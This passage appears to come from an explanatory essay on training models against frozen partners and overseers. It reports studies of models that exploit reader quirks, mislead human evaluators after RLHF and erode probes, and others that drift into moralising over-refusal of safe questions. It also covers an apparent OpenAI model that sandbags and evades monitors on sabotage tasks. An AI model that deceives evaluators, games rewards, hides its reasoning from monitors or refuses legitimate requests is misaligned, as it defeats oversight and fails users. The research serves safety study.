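That model acted without an adviser. An adviser trained on the same score might write "Read target.txt first", and any overseer could see what was wrong with that. "Use version 2.1 of this library" is just as clear, but an overseer who does not know about a security hole in version 2.1 will let it through. Harm can also build up over several messages that are each easy to understand, for instance if one switches off a log and another, a week later, widens a permission.

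The partner's own safety training may stop some of this, and freezing the partner at least prevents further training from eroding it. But the partner's resistance can depend heavily on wording. Fel and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model before and after two standard kinds of training against harmful answers. On plain requests, its harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.70 to 0.25 with one method and 0.27 with the other. When the testers began the model's answer with a few compliant words, harmfulness fell only from 0.81 to 0.55 and 0.74, respectively. This test is harsher than what most advisers pose, because they do not normally write the opening of their partner's answer.

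If an adviser's partner refuses a plain request and the task then fails, training will favour whichever wording gets the partner to comply. Newer partners may be harder to persuade. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessor to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), based on human and automated attacks. That robustness may protect less against a module whose training allows more attempts at the same partner than the attackers had.

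### Studying a partner that stays the same

A frozen partner is useful in practice because engineers can study it once and keep using the results. They can record how it responds to many kinds of instruction and give the overseer a list of its habits. They can also compare it with substitutes throughout a training run. If the trained module's advantage grows with its usual partner but shrinks with a substitute, the module must have changed, because neither partner has. With co-training, either model could be responsible.

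The weakness of this approach is that engineers usually study the partner on ordinary messages, and training may move the module towards unusual ones. An honest audit can therefore miss a phrase that later becomes common. In an invented example, one ordinary message in 10,000 contains a phrase that the partner misinterprets. Engineers who check 3,000 ordinary messages have a 74 per cent chance of never seeing it. If using the phrase increases the reward by 0.2 compared with plain wording, and the KL penalty has β = 0.02, then by the formula for the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The phrase ends up in 69 per cent of the module's messages.

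Engineers therefore have to repeat the audit on the module's own messages at several points in training.

### Varying the partner

Training with more than one partner reduces what the module gains from exploiting any single partner's habits. In the review task, suppose the user wants ten words. One partner writes fewer words than requested, and another writes exactly the number requested.

| Advice | Partner that writes too little | Accurate partner | Average reward |
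|---|---|---|---|
| "About ten words" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| "About twelve words" | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

With three accurate partners for every one that writes too little, the honest request now scores slightly higher on average, at 0.95 against 0.86. This works only if the module cannot detect which partner will read its message. Otherwise it can ask the partner that writes too little for twelve words and the accurate ones for ten. It also fails if all the partners write too little.

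Using a variety of partners is more expensive and reduces performance. Each partner needs its own audit. If messages in the same group go to different partners, their rewards partly reflect which partner was more capable, so engineers must either send every message to every partner or use one partner for the whole group. The module also can't tailor its advice to a particular partner, even in harmless ways.

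Replacing the partner from time to time takes less compute than running several at once. But the module can adapt to each new partner, and a replacement may have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked, as newer versions of KataGo did. A replacement that has trained on the module's messages may also pick up their conventions. For most systems, a sensible compromise is to train with one or a few frozen partners and keep another out of training for testing.

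### When the frozen reader is the overseer

In all these arrangements, the partner acts and somebody else judges the messages. Engineers can also have the frozen reader judge the messages and use its judgments as the reward. The model being trained then learns to write messages the reader approves, so it can learn to exploit any error the reader makes.

Fel and colleagues tried this with harmful requests. They trained the Mistral model and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. To measure harmfulness, they subtracted a model's average internal activity on safe answers from its average on harmful ones. They scored an answer as more harmful the further its activity lay along the resulting direction. In the version with a frozen reader, an unchanging copy of the original model read each answer, and this score was the whole reward. The only other restraint was a KL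 penalty.

They compared this with an earlier method that uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They attached the probe to the model being trained and refitted it after every update. Backpropagation ran through the probe, so training could lower the harmfulness score by changing the model's internal activity directly, as well as by changing what the model wrote.

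The team then used answers kept out of training to test whether a probe fitted before training could still distinguish harmful answers from safe ones. A score of 1 means the probe always ranks the harmful answer higher, and 0.5 is chance.

| Source of the training signal | Harmfulness, Mistral | Original probe, Mistral | Original probe, Llama | Safe questions answered, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
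| None (before training) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 98% |
| Updated probe, with backpropagation | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 98% |
| Updated direction, as a reward only | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 80% |
| Direction in a frozen copy, as a reward only | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 80% |

Backpropagation through the reader seems to degrade the original probe. In runs that used it, the original probe's score fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the training probe was fixed or refitted. The score stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 when the same training probe supplied only a reward. In other runs, the frozen copy preserved the original probe much better than the updated probe did, but the updated probe did equally well when it served only as a reward, so freezing does not explain the difference.

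A module that writes text for a separate partner is safer than one that sends vectors and learns by backpropagation, because no gradient passes through the text.

In these runs, fitting a new probe repaired the damage. Scores recovered to 0.84 to 0.86, so the models still represented harmfulness, but in a form that the old probe misread. Constant refitting is not a general solution, however. In a small artificial network, the team repeatedly removed the direction that carried one feature. When they recalculated the direction at least every ten steps, the network moved the feature into a nonlinear code. The network still used the feature as before, but linear probes could hardly detect it, although a more complex probe could read it almost perfectly.

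### Sermons and strings of refusals

The frozen-reader models had low harmfulness scores, but they also refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe questions, compared with 2 to 10 per cent for the models trained through the probe. The team selected only versions that answered at least 80 per cent of safe questions, because a model that never answers would get a perfect score for harmlessness.

Longer training made the problem worse. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, harmfulness was still 0.01, and the original probe still scored 0.85 for Mistral and 0.86 for Llama. But Mistral answered only 40 per cent of safe questions, and Llama only 58 per cent. Their replies to harmful questions had grown to the maximum length and consisted of moralising speeches or chains of refusal phrases. When asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral generated "I am not a lawyer and I strongly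 condemn any illegal activities". Llama generated a series of broken phrases about legality and ethics.

A person would immediately recognise this text as useless. The frozen reader kept rewarding it because the reward didn't require answers to be useful. Fel and colleagues conclude that the text still has to be constrained by a KL penalty or a length limit. These runs used one random seed each, so another run might fail sooner or in a different way.

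The puzzle experiment had a better result, across three seeds. It added a penalty to the task reward, based on the score from a frozen reader, a larger model with 35 billion parameters. The trained models almost stopped opening the forbidden file and solved 96 to 98 per cent of the puzzles honestly. A speech about ethics would have earned nothing, because the model still had to reach the target number. This supports combining an overseer's score with a task that a model cannot pass by writing empty text, although the runs lasted only 150 updates and the results might have worsened with longer training.

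### Training for human approval

A model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of human readers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's judgements. The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs.

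For the reading task, the reward came from networks that imitated human judgements. For programming, the model was rewarded for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

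| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0 → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7 → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6 → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. On the reading task, the trained model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. On the programming task, it wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests. One program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless.

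An appendix reports results for models rewarded for true correctness instead. These models gave more correct outputs, but approval rose only slightly or fell. People accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training on the imitated judgements. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators marked themselves unsure.

A module rewarded for its partner's success is closer to this second set-up. It has no incentive to persuade the overseer, which removes the main danger in the approval experiments. But its reward also doesn't encourage advice that is clear or convincing to a person, so an overseer may reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

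A later proposal, Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, aims to train overseers without relying on what people find convincing. It would teach an assistant to predict the results of experiments on another model. The experiments are computer programs, so running one gives the correct result. One example tests whether a model deliberately does worse when it recognizes that it is being evaluated. But that program uses a second language model to judge the quality of the work, so the "correct" result is based on the judge's ratings. An assistant trained this way could learn to find the judge's mistakes along with real faults in the model under study.

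### Keeping the overseer out of the reward

AI companies have applied a similar lesson to their models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. In 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor reading this reasoning was very effective at catching an agent that tried to subvert the tests of its code. If the reward also depended on how the reasoning looked, a model could learn to leave out the incriminating parts and keep cheating. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, published in May 2026, gives this risk as the reason for a policy against grading chains of thought.

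The policy has proved hard to follow. OpenAI disclosed in the same statement that automated graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, the degree to which a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis. Anthropic made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected two earlier models.

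In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues reinforcement learning on a frontier model. The Indian Express reported that its guidelines include hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders.

By then OpenAI had found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated existing models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring. OpenAI now reported that Astra controlled its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

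Those evasion results come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But monitorability also declined on the company's standard evaluations, according to Astra's system card as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial". If OpenAI kept to its policy of hiding the reasoning from graders while training Astra, that policy was not enough to keep the reasoning informative.

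### A model that reads its own reasoning

Astra uses the same weights to write and read its reasoning, as in the later version of Viteri and colleagues' method, whereas a module writes messages for a separate, frozen model. Without a frozen reader, Astra could develop a private code, but OpenAI has seen no evidence of hidden reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

When graders can't see the reasoning, training no longer rewards it for pleasing them, but still shapes it. When an attempt succeeds, the update makes the whole attempt more probable, including the reasoning. Training therefore favors reasoning that is useful to whatever reads it next, as it does with an adviser's message. Fel and colleagues point out that rewarding only outcomes gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning legible.

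A single model may also not need to write its reasoning down. It can act on what it has worked out internally, whereas a partner that lacks some piece of information can get it only from the message. This difference fits OpenAI's suggestion that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. On such tasks, the chain of thought may contain nothing incriminating for an overseer to find.

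Developers could still use the frozen reader from Viteri and colleagues' 2025 version as a test outside training. They would give an earlier copy of a model only the newer model's reasoning and record how often the earlier copy reaches the same answer. This would show whether an earlier model can still follow what the new one writes. Using the result as a reward would mean grading the reasoning, which OpenAI's policy forbids.
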